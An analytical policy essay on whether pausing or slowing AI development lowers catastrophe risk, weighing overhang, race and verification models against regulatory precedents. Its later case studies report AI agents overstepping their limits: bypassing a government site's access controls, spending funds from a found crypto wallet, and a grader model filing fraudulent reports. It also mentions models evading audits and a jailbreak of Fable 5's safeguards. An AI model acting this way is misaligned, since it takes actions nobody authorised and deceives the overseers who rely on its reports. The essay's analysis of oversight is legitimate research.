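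Such a test would be hard to run well. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, described some of the problems in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Models can learn to evade the tools that inspect their internal workings, evaluators often use far less compute than real users do, and some models have surpassed the experts who grade them. A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being audited.

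Even a reliable audit would measure ordinary misbehaviour, so people would still have to judge how that relates to the chance of a catastrophe. But the results could rule out some of the most important possibilities. If the improvements repeatedly carried over to stronger models, it would be hard to argue that extra time achieves nothing. A delay for alignment research would be hard to defend if six months of well-funded research made no difference to several generations of models.

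## How a slowdown could itself raise the danger

Even if extra time lets researchers make each model safer, slowing down could make the world more dangerous. AI might advance in a sudden jump once the slowdown ends, or a less careful developer might take the lead. A temporary ban might never end, and governments might need frightening powers to enforce it.

### What piles up during a pause

During a pause, unused compute and ideas can pile up into an overhang. Suppose companies stop training frontier models for two years but keep buying chips, so that their compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At those rates, the size of the jump depends on what else stops:

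| What continues during a two-year pause | Growth in the largest possible training run, counting better algorithms |
|---|---|
| Chip purchases and algorithm research | 128-fold |
| Chip purchases only | 16-fold |
| Algorithm research only | 8-fold |
| Neither | None |

The figures for algorithms are probably too high, because research on algorithms needs compute for experiments and fewer people would work on it during a pause.

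Without a pause, companies would make the same 128-fold gain gradually, and people could deal with each model's problems before the next one arrived. An overhang could shorten that time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates that going from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months without a pause, 11.2 months if a company first pauses for a year while its compute keeps growing, and 6.5 months after a two-year pause.

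The two-year pause therefore delays the final model by only about a year, so it gives up fewer benefits than its length suggests. The pause still lowers the risk in Gan's model, but that model leaves out any harm from giving schools, courts and armies less time to adapt.

Limiting chip production would shrink the overhang. In a discussion of the online post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one participant said that most advocates of a pause want to limit the supply of chips to AI companies. But limiting production would also slow robotics, making the delay more harmful. The other remedy is to control the restart, as Gan's learn-then-replay plan does by holding companies to their original pace. This requires a rule that still binds companies after the pause, when they have the most to gain from speeding up.

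The fear of an overhang also conflicts with wolajacy's fear that investment would not return after a pause. If investors stopped paying for chips, much less unused compute would be available when the pause ended.

### How far behind the rivals are

Carlsmith uses an example with two countries to illustrate the risk that slowing down lets a rival build superintelligence first. If the first country builds it, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if its less careful competitor does, the chance is 60%. If the first country could cut its own risk to 30% by slowing down, doing so would lower the overall risk unless the competitor's chance of building it first rose from zero to more than two-thirds. If slowing down cut the first country's risk only to 45%, that threshold would fall to one-third. The argument about rivals is therefore strongest when extra time does little to improve safety.

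Whether a slowdown raises the danger also depends on how close the rivals are. One common measure compares closed models, which people can use only through the company that owns them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

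Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, compared closed models with GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in that field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gave four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

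None of these figures measures one country's lead over another. Ergo's six-month lag is within the United States. Companies in both countries can also keep their best models private, and Raschka counts only public ones. His measure changes even when nobody does any research. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag had grown to 93 days by December because 29 more days had passed.

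A country's lead also depends on its chips, researchers and money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-run gap between open and closed models as mainly a question of economics, and criticises the simpler story that China will inevitably catch up. The estimates by Amodei and Sacks that China is six to twelve months behind do compare countries, but they are judgements by people with a stake in the dispute.

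The open-weight gap matters more directly for misuse. If a company withholds a model for six months to keep it from criminals, the criminals may be able to download an equally capable open-weight model before then. Such a delay protects people only if they use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing the security flaws that the model can find.

### How long a lead lasts after the leader stops

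A country that is six months behind would not necessarily catch up six months after the leader paused, because followers make some of their progress by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, they have less left to copy. For a follower that had been keeping pace, Gan derives this formula for constant research speeds:

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If four-fifths of its progress comes from copying, u is 4 and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. If none comes from copying, the lead lasts six months.

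Nobody has measured that share. Gan infers 81% from the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up. A follower that depended less on copying would overtake a paused leader sooner.

Gan then simulates what happens if the leading country slows down while the other races. He usually assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first of them has AI that outperforms top experts, perhaps because it can defend the world against the other's systems. The results look very different if both countries continue until they reach that level:

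| What the leading country does | Catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if both countries continue |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses all its compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
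| Sets a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Makes companies use older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

A unilateral pause can therefore lower the total risk even with a reckless rival, but it achieves little if the rival's AI remains dangerous. The risk ceiling, which the AI Futures Project considers the ideal form of pacing, does worse than racing on the first assumption. It lowers the risk from the leader's own AI when there is no rival. But with a rival, it slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same stage. Gan's result is a good reason not to impose such a ceiling in one country alone.

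### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

If both countries pause AI development but continue safety research, neither gains on the other. In Gan's simulations, a mutual pause of 12 months lowers the risk from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 6.7%. Both results assume that nobody cheats and that the danger ends once the first country arrives. If both countries instead continue to the end after a 24-month pause, the risk is 79%.

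During a pause, each country has to be able to respond in time if the other cheats, and this gets harder because compute keeps growing. A country that starts a secret programme in the second year has far more chips than one that starts on the first day, so it needs less time to reach the frontier where development was paused, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time if it starts cheating | Value of the agreement after inspection costs (racing is worth 1) |
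|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Gan works out when the agreement would fail as follows:

1. For each country, a kept agreement is worth 2.5, successful cheating is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1.
2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
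3. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to find a secret programme, so both countries must pay for more inspection to keep the chance at 32%.
4. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. At the cost Gan assumes, inspection becomes too expensive when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

Halving the cost of inspection would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, and inspectors could verify it, the agreement would last until month 25.5. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Limiting chip production would therefore both prolong the agreement and shrink the overhang.

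Similar countries would find an agreement harder. A follower that had as much compute as the leader, but was still six months behind and no longer copying the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's usual inspection cost, the two countries could never sustain a pause. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035.

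### How much of the clock is assumed

As in Gan's model of a single country, the main inputs about speed and danger are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumed a rate of compute growth and assumed that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. He also chose how much countries value survival and control, the cost of inspection, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. He says no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

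When the agreement fails depends heavily on these choices. The countries in his main example think an open race carries a 40% risk, much less than the 80% in his simulations. If he uses the simulated risks instead, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't carry out its threat to restart it. If he assumes that a single company at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

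Gan also treats passing the frozen frontier as a decisive victory. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final level first. So cheating is tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example as a military advantage.

Other assumptions are too favourable to the agreement. A 32% chance of discovery means 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed, which would reassure few governments. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much inspection at the start of the pause. Both countries would agree to pay for that only if inspection cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

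Carlsmith is more hopeful about the incentives. He argues that a country may prefer to go slowly as long as its competitor does too, because rushing would endanger its own people. In his example, the risk of extinction is 10% if neither country rushes and 50% if only the first one does. Gan instead assumes that cheating alone raises the risk from 10% to only 20%, which each country would accept in exchange for control. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, countries would no longer prefer to cheat if that risk were above 34%. If two governments both believed the risk was that high, they would need little inspection to keep their promises, but each would have to be confident that the other believed it.

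Gan finds that countries have less and less time to respond to cheating as long as compute keeps growing. This result is more reliable than Gan's figure of 18.9 months, which is not a forecast.

### Whether a temporary pause would become permanent

Barnett fears that a pause would never end, the opposite of the collapse that Gan fears. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban the technology openly, extend a pause meant to be short, or set rules so strict that nobody could comply.

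Barnett's main example of an extended pause is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government intended it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Bans on human cloning have also lasted. But he also lists moratoriums that ended fairly soon, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and a 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

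The German case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had only recently postponed the closures. Cloning is also a poor comparison, because banning it deprives few people of anything they want. By contrast, businesses and patients would press governments to resume AI development, which supports Grace's reply that people are unlikely to give up something so valuable forever.

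Barnett's stronger argument is that a pause may be hard to end. If a law requires companies to prove that a new model is safe, they may fail for decades, since an AI could hide its intentions even from careful inspectors. Westover's view that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case supports this. An overhang would make ending the pause harder still, because a government that expected a sudden jump in capabilities would hesitate to allow it.

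However, Barnett also argues that a long ban would be extremely hard to enforce. Countries can't even stop one another from becoming tax havens, and a country that developed AI alone could gain far more than a tax haven does. He thinks maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. If he is right, a ban without such a state would fail long before it became permanent.

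A very long ban would also prolong people's exposure to other threats. If those threats had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, as Carlsmith supposes, a 50-year ban would add about five percentage points to the chance that civilisation ends. For this reason, he criticises advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety.

A fixed end date would make a permanent ban less likely, but the pause might end before anyone had learned enough. A better rule might let the pause expire unless a legislature voted to renew it, and state in advance what evidence would justify renewal.

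### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith worries more about the concentration of power than about any other way restraint could do more harm than good. He worries much less about ordinary national regulation. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any and leaves several manufacturers free to compete. An AI regulator could likewise approve models without controlling them.

No neutral regulator has authority over the United States and China, so to slow AI worldwide, countries might merge their work into one project, or one country might use AI to gain military dominance and force the others to comply. In either case, a small group could control both the rules and the most powerful AI. If that group abused its position, people might have no way to remove it.

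Better algorithms would make enforcement more intrusive over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, someone with 1% of the leader's compute could match a paused frontier in about four and a half years. By then, a rule for training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would have to cover runs of 10^24 to catch equally capable models. Barnett estimated in 2023 that a run of that size cost about $1 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Governments can inspect large data centres without watching ordinary people, but stopping secret research on algorithms would require much more surveillance, a prospect Carlsmith finds very frightening.

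He thinks controls on compute alone could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. A short pause would therefore need much less surveillance than a ban lasting decades.

Unrestrained AI development could concentrate power too, in a company or government that gets far ahead. Slowing down would give people time to strengthen courts, elections and other checks, and might stop one country from gaining permanent military superiority. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent and giving their powers an end date. He doesn't claim to know whether restraint would, on balance, concentrate or disperse power.

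He also thinks that people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could help authoritarian states. If democracies lost their lead, a dictatorship with superior AI might dominate the world permanently. A mutual freeze would reduce this danger, but democracies could still lose some of their lead if they had to share technical secrets to get further work approved.

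### Whether a pause would cause a backlash

Carlsmith also fears that a badly run slowdown could polarise the public without making anyone safer. Bostrom similarly worries that a premature pause would put people off a later one.

Grace predicts the opposite in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026). She thinks many people dislike AI but believe they can't stop it, so one successful pause would show them that they can. Governments would also learn how to run a pause before their survival depended on it. She adds that governments can't count on stopping at the last safe moment, because organising a pause takes time.

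Readers disputed this by pointing to the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments learned a lot about vaccines and emergency measures, but opponents of restrictions also became better organised. But lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's life, whereas a pause in frontier training would leave existing AI products on sale. One reader thought an early pause was equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one, and was most worried about a unilateral pause that let China catch up while the immediate danger was still low.

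Some people now regard the 2023 open letter as premature, but it evidently didn't make later support for a slowdown impossible, since the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress in 2026. This is only a little evidence about how people would react to an actual pause, which would impose burdens the letter didn't and so might cause a much stronger reaction.

### Which objections apply to every slowdown

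Of these dangers, only longer exposure to existing threats, including existing AI models, comes with every kind of slowdown. It adds little risk over a few months, but it becomes a serious objection when a slowdown lasts for decades or no longer makes AI safer.

The other dangers depend on how the slowdown is designed. An overhang can follow even a global pause that everyone obeys, if chip production and research continue and nobody controls the restart. The argument about rivals applies mainly to unilateral slowing and to agreements that countries can't verify. A slowdown risks becoming permanent mainly when its rules have no realistic condition for ending, and it risks concentrating power mainly when enforcement has to be worldwide.

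Reducing one of these dangers often increases another. An agreement with China would deal with the main rival but might require a powerful international body. Limits on chips would shrink the overhang but would make AI more expensive for everyone.

Milder measures avoid most of these conflicts. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is expected to cause a delay of about two months, which would use up only part of a six-month lead. A national regulator could enforce the wait without controlling any AI. But it is still a short version of the lag on research models that raised the total risk in Gan's simulations, so regulators would need to watch how quickly rivals were catching up. A worldwide ban lasting decades would have to overcome nearly every objection.

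## What would show that safety rules improve outcomes

Researchers can test whether a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe changed what companies do and whether those changes made dangerous events less likely, and they can measure what users lost. They can't judge the rule by counting catastrophes, because there may be one or none. Economists have studied what happened when rules became stricter for drugs, data protection and nuclear power, which all have longer records than AI.

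### Why years without a disaster prove little

Suppose a rule either cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% or does nothing. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 97% if the rule works and 94% if it doesn't, so someone who was 50% confident that it works should be 50.8% confident after three such years. It would take about 227 years without a catastrophe to raise the odds that the rule works from even to ten to one. Three years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the danger was imaginary.

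Smaller events are more useful because there are more of them. Other industries collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to suggest how the United States could collect reports about AI. Near misses are evidence about catastrophes only if the two have similar causes. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is a plausible early form of losing control of AI, unlike a chatbot that gives bad legal advice.

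### Testing a rule link by link

The argument for a safety rule is a chain. The rule has to change behaviour, the new behaviour has to lower risk, and the reduction has to be worth more than it costs. Each link needs its own evidence:

| Link | What to measure | Usable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The rule changes behaviour | Time spent on testing, launches delayed, safeguards added | Companies or countries with and without the rule, before and after it starts |
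| The behaviour lowers risk | Successful attacks on safeguards, serious incidents per million hours of use | Blind tests of old and new safeguards, or incident rates as a rule reaches different companies at different times |
| The gain exceeds the cost | Work lost, treatments delayed, harmless requests blocked | Users who lose access and similar users who keep it |

A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because AI companies change their practices quickly even without new laws. Suppose companies covered by a new law go from 20 days of testing per model to 50, while companies outside it go from 20 to 35. The law probably explains 15 of the 30 extra days. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful at the frontier, where the few companies copy one another. If a government applied the rule to some companies earlier than others, those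 still waiting could serve as the comparison group. Choosing the order at random would be better still, because the most careful companies tend to volunteer first.

In a blind test of safeguards, testers attack an old and a new version without knowing which is which. They also send harmless requests to measure how often each version blocks legitimate work. Showing that a new safeguard cut successful attacks from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 harmful requests for each version. Even if 300 attacks all failed, the safeguard could still have a failure rate of 1%, and a determined attacker can try far more than 300 times.

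Incident counts can also mislead when a reporting rule leads companies to notice more of their incidents. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and notices 20. After the rule takes effect, it has 50 and notices 40. The published count has doubled, although the number of incidents has halved.

A second, independent search helps correct for this. If the company finds 20 incidents, outsiders find 15, and 10 are on both lists, the outsiders found half of the company's incidents. They probably found about half of all incidents too, which puts the total near 30. The true number may be higher, because the most obvious incidents are easy for both to find.

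Researchers can also compare incident reports with public attention. From October 2025 to March 2026, monthly reports on X of AI systems scheming in ordinary use rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Attention alone doesn't seem to explain the rise in reports, but people were probably also using agents more.

Uncertainty about each step between a rule and lower risk reduces the rule's expected benefit. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rule changes behaviour and, if it does, a 40% chance that the change lowers catastrophe risk by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.28 points. For people alive today who face a 20% risk, that would justify a delay of about six months, since a one-year delay needs a reduction of about 0.5 points to break even. Much weaker evidence would be enough to justify a rule that causes no delay.

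### Drug approval

In 1962 the United States began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. Companies introduced about 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The drop doesn't prove that patients lost anything, because the law was supposed to keep useless drugs off the market.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth. He used data on demand and experts' evaluations of drugs to compare the benefits lost on effective drugs with the money saved on ineffective ones, and the losses were much larger. He found that the law's net harm to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

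His conclusion depends on how many drugs would have reached the market without the law. Other economists later used the British drug industry as a control. Research productivity had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States, which suggests that the law caused part of the American decline.

*Peltzman Revisited* applies Peltzman's approach to two more recent cases in which the government relaxed its rules. After a 2017 law lowered barriers to making generic drugs, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. This discouraged innovation, but the gain to consumers outweighed the loss. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". These results support his view that barriers to entry can do great harm, though a vaccine in a pandemic is an unusually favourable case for speed.

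Drug approval is the closest precedent for Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block a model. But the 1962 law targeted drugs that didn't work, and companies already had to show that their drugs were safe. So although Peltzman's result is good evidence that a rule can cause large losses nobody sees, it is of little use for judging tests for dangerous models. Mistakes about drugs are also easier to correct than mistakes about models.

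The usual standard for drug trials allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strict the standard should be for each disease. It weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, using data on how much the disease shortens and damages lives. In the 2015 working paper, the usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, and too lax for prostate cancer. The best thresholds were 27.9% and 1.2% respectively.

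The same method can be applied to AI, but with less certain numbers. Suppose one new model in 100 is dangerous, holding back a safe one costs $1 billion, and releasing a dangerous one does $500 billion of damage. A strict test holds back 20% of safe models and misses 5% of dangerous ones. A lenient test holds back 2% and misses 20%. The average loss per model is $0.45 billion with the strict test and $1.02 billion with the lenient one. If a dangerous model would do only $50 billion of damage, the losses are $0.22 billion and $0.12 billion, so the lenient test is better. Medical researchers can look up how many people a disease kills, but for AI, both the share of dangerous models and the size of the damage are guesses.

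### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made app developers ask permission before using personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and let customers see, correct and erase their data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

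Janßen and colleagues then built an economic model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to make them. They estimated that in the long run the law would reduce both app use and consumer surplus by about a third. Consumer surplus is the value users get from the apps beyond what they pay for them.

Critics replied that the study had no control group and left out an important variable, so its estimate of how many apps the law drove out was probably too high. If an app store removed low-quality apps in the same months, for example, a before-and-after comparison would include those removals in the law's estimated effect. The objection matters more for the claim that the law removed a third of all apps than for the general finding that it discouraged developers.

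The estimate also covers only the law's costs. European apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022), but Janßen and colleagues did not estimate the value of the extra privacy. Someone who values privacy highly could accept all their figures and still support the law.

Much of the loss described in the GDPR study comes from apps that developers never made, and AI rules could cause similar hidden losses. But the study's estimate of the size of the effect doesn't apply to frontier rules. GDPR covered a huge number of small developers, many of whom earned little from their apps. California's Senate Bill 53 covers only the largest models, and the few companies that can afford to train one are unlikely to stop because of the paperwork. The study is more relevant to rules that would also cover the thousands of small firms building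 products on top of frontier models.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear plants stopped operating and power companies burned fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. Prices rose more in some regions than in others, partly because some had relied more on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used these regional differences and found that as prices rose, people used less energy and more died in very cold weather. Comparing regions is a stronger design than comparing the whole country before and after the accident, because anything that affected every region equally can't explain the differences between them.

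An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and projections put eventual deaths from radiation at 130. In a summary of that version, Neidell and colleagues wrote that, if their estimates applied to the whole country, higher electricity prices had within four years probably caused more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 article still reports the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident.

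The comparison was the wrong one for judging the shutdown, which could only prevent deaths from another accident, not those caused by the 2011 accident. Japan had had one accident of this size in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power, which suggests a chance of roughly 9% in any four years. If a second accident would also have caused about 1,360 deaths, four years of shutdown prevented about 120 expected deaths. On these rough figures, the shutdown still did far more harm than good, unless it prevented an accident much worse than Fukushima.

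Fukushima also shows that a precaution can kill people unconnected to the danger it is meant to prevent. For AI, this is mainly a warning about taking away tools that hospitals or utilities already rely on. The 9% came from a record of accidents, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the chance of one.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations instead of the public. It feared that attackers would use the model to break into computers, and wanted the makers of important software to find and fix flaws in that software first. About 50 partners took part in the programme, Project Glasswing. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that nobody, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model safely.

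Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic feared. It separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing code that exploits it. For writing exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute had also found it more capable than earlier models in its own tests.

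The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so much of the rise may have come from searching harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program whose developers had already tried other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Researchers could separate the effect of the model's skill from that of the spending by running an older and a newer model on the same code with the same budget and having reviewers judge the results blind.

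The programme had some benefits. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In total, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

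Finding a flaw only protects users once someone fixes it, and volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that Anthropic scanned. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that 5,087 flaws of all kinds, found by several Claude models, had been reported by 2 November, with 629 known fixes. The share fixed was therefore about 12%, compared with 6% in May according to Cloud Security Alliance figures.

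Outsiders have questioned these numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked them for the security firm VulnCheck when the programme was almost five months old. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its detailed ledger. Infrequent updates to the ledger may explain some of the gap. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so those fixes didn't depend on the programme. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has a reason to withhold some of them, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

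Some people also got around the restriction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. A handful of curious users is much less dangerous than open access, but a study would be wrong to assume that nobody outside the programme had the model.

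The public waited about nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. In that time the best model was unavailable to scientists, businesses and small software makers who could have used it to find flaws in their own products. Nobody can reliably estimate what they lost, or what attacks an open release would have caused. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a rough comparison, since it was about as capable as an early version of Mythos Preview and its release caused no cyber catastrophe. But the version that Anthropic's partners received was much better at exploits, so an open release could have gone worse.

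Anthropic later gave about 150 more organisations access to the model. If it had randomised the order, researchers could have compared break-ins and repair times between organisations with early access and those still waiting. This would have measured what defenders gain from early access, but not what attackers would have done with the model, which was the reason for restricting it.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

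On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government barred foreigners from using it and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including a Chinese one that anyone could download, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit.

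If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 for 19 days barely reduced what attackers could do, because they could have used the other models. Anthropic's test is a good way to check this because it measures what the restricted model adds to the tools people already have. But Anthropic ran the test on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and tested only the technique in the Amazon report. The government may also have worried about other ways around the safeguards that nobody had found yet.

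The withdrawal led to a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about misuse. It might have done all this without the withdrawal, since it was already working with the government on testing.

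Some drawbacks continued after the 19 days. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and sends anyone it blocks to an older model. A 99% success rate against one attack is therefore an incomplete result. A blind test would also measure how many legitimate tasks the classifier interrupts and how many new attacks it stops.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but neither of its statements includes an estimate of what they lost. They kept access to its other models, so the loss was the difference between those models and Fable 5. Because the order came without warning, researchers could estimate this loss from usage records. They could compare customers who switched to Fable 5 in its first three days with similar customers who did not, and check whether the first group got less done from 12 June to 1 July. Three days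 is a short baseline, and early adopters are not typical customers, but few changes in access to a frontier model have been so sudden.

Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no known safeguard resists every attack. It still accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear legal process. A single order without detailed reasons is poor evidence of how such a process would work.

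### OpenAI's published incidents

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company set up a public page for incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. By mid-October 2026 the page listed 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the earliest happened in January and the latest on 6 October, with most in May or June.

In one incident, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task, after questioning whether it was allowed to and deciding that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

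OpenAI often took months to notice that its agents had misbehaved, so the cluster of incidents dated early summer doesn't show that the agents later improved. The four cases it added in October all dated from June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and the company finds half at once and half four months later. A chart drawn in October would show ten for May and five for September even though nothing had changed. The figures for autumn 2026 will be of little use for judging improvement until at least early 2027.

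The count also has no denominator. Nineteen incidents in a few thousand agent runs would be alarming, while 19 in a billion would suggest that serious failures are rare. And OpenAI's list is incomplete. In September, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission. If OpenAI published every affected site it knew of, the overlap with the researchers' list would give a rough idea of how many sites both had missed.

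Automated monitoring can also be unreliable. In the hospital case, the AI system that graded the agent's work didn't consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. In the 6 October incident, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A fall in the incidents that AI graders report could therefore mean that the graders have got worse.

Incident counts are easier to interpret when incidents are graded by severity, because the extra incidents that better monitoring catches will mostly be minor. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by outside evaluators, uses four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. It includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, and warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much worse ones.

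Publishing the incidents has probably been worth it. Publishing them delays no model, and it gives outsiders cases to study and a list to compare with their own. OpenAI has also responded to the incidents by cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing, and by monitoring all of that activity for misbehaviour. When OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. However, replaying old failures doesn't show how the safeguards would handle new ones, and losing internet access may slow some research. No one knows how much OpenAI would have changed if it had kept the incidents private.

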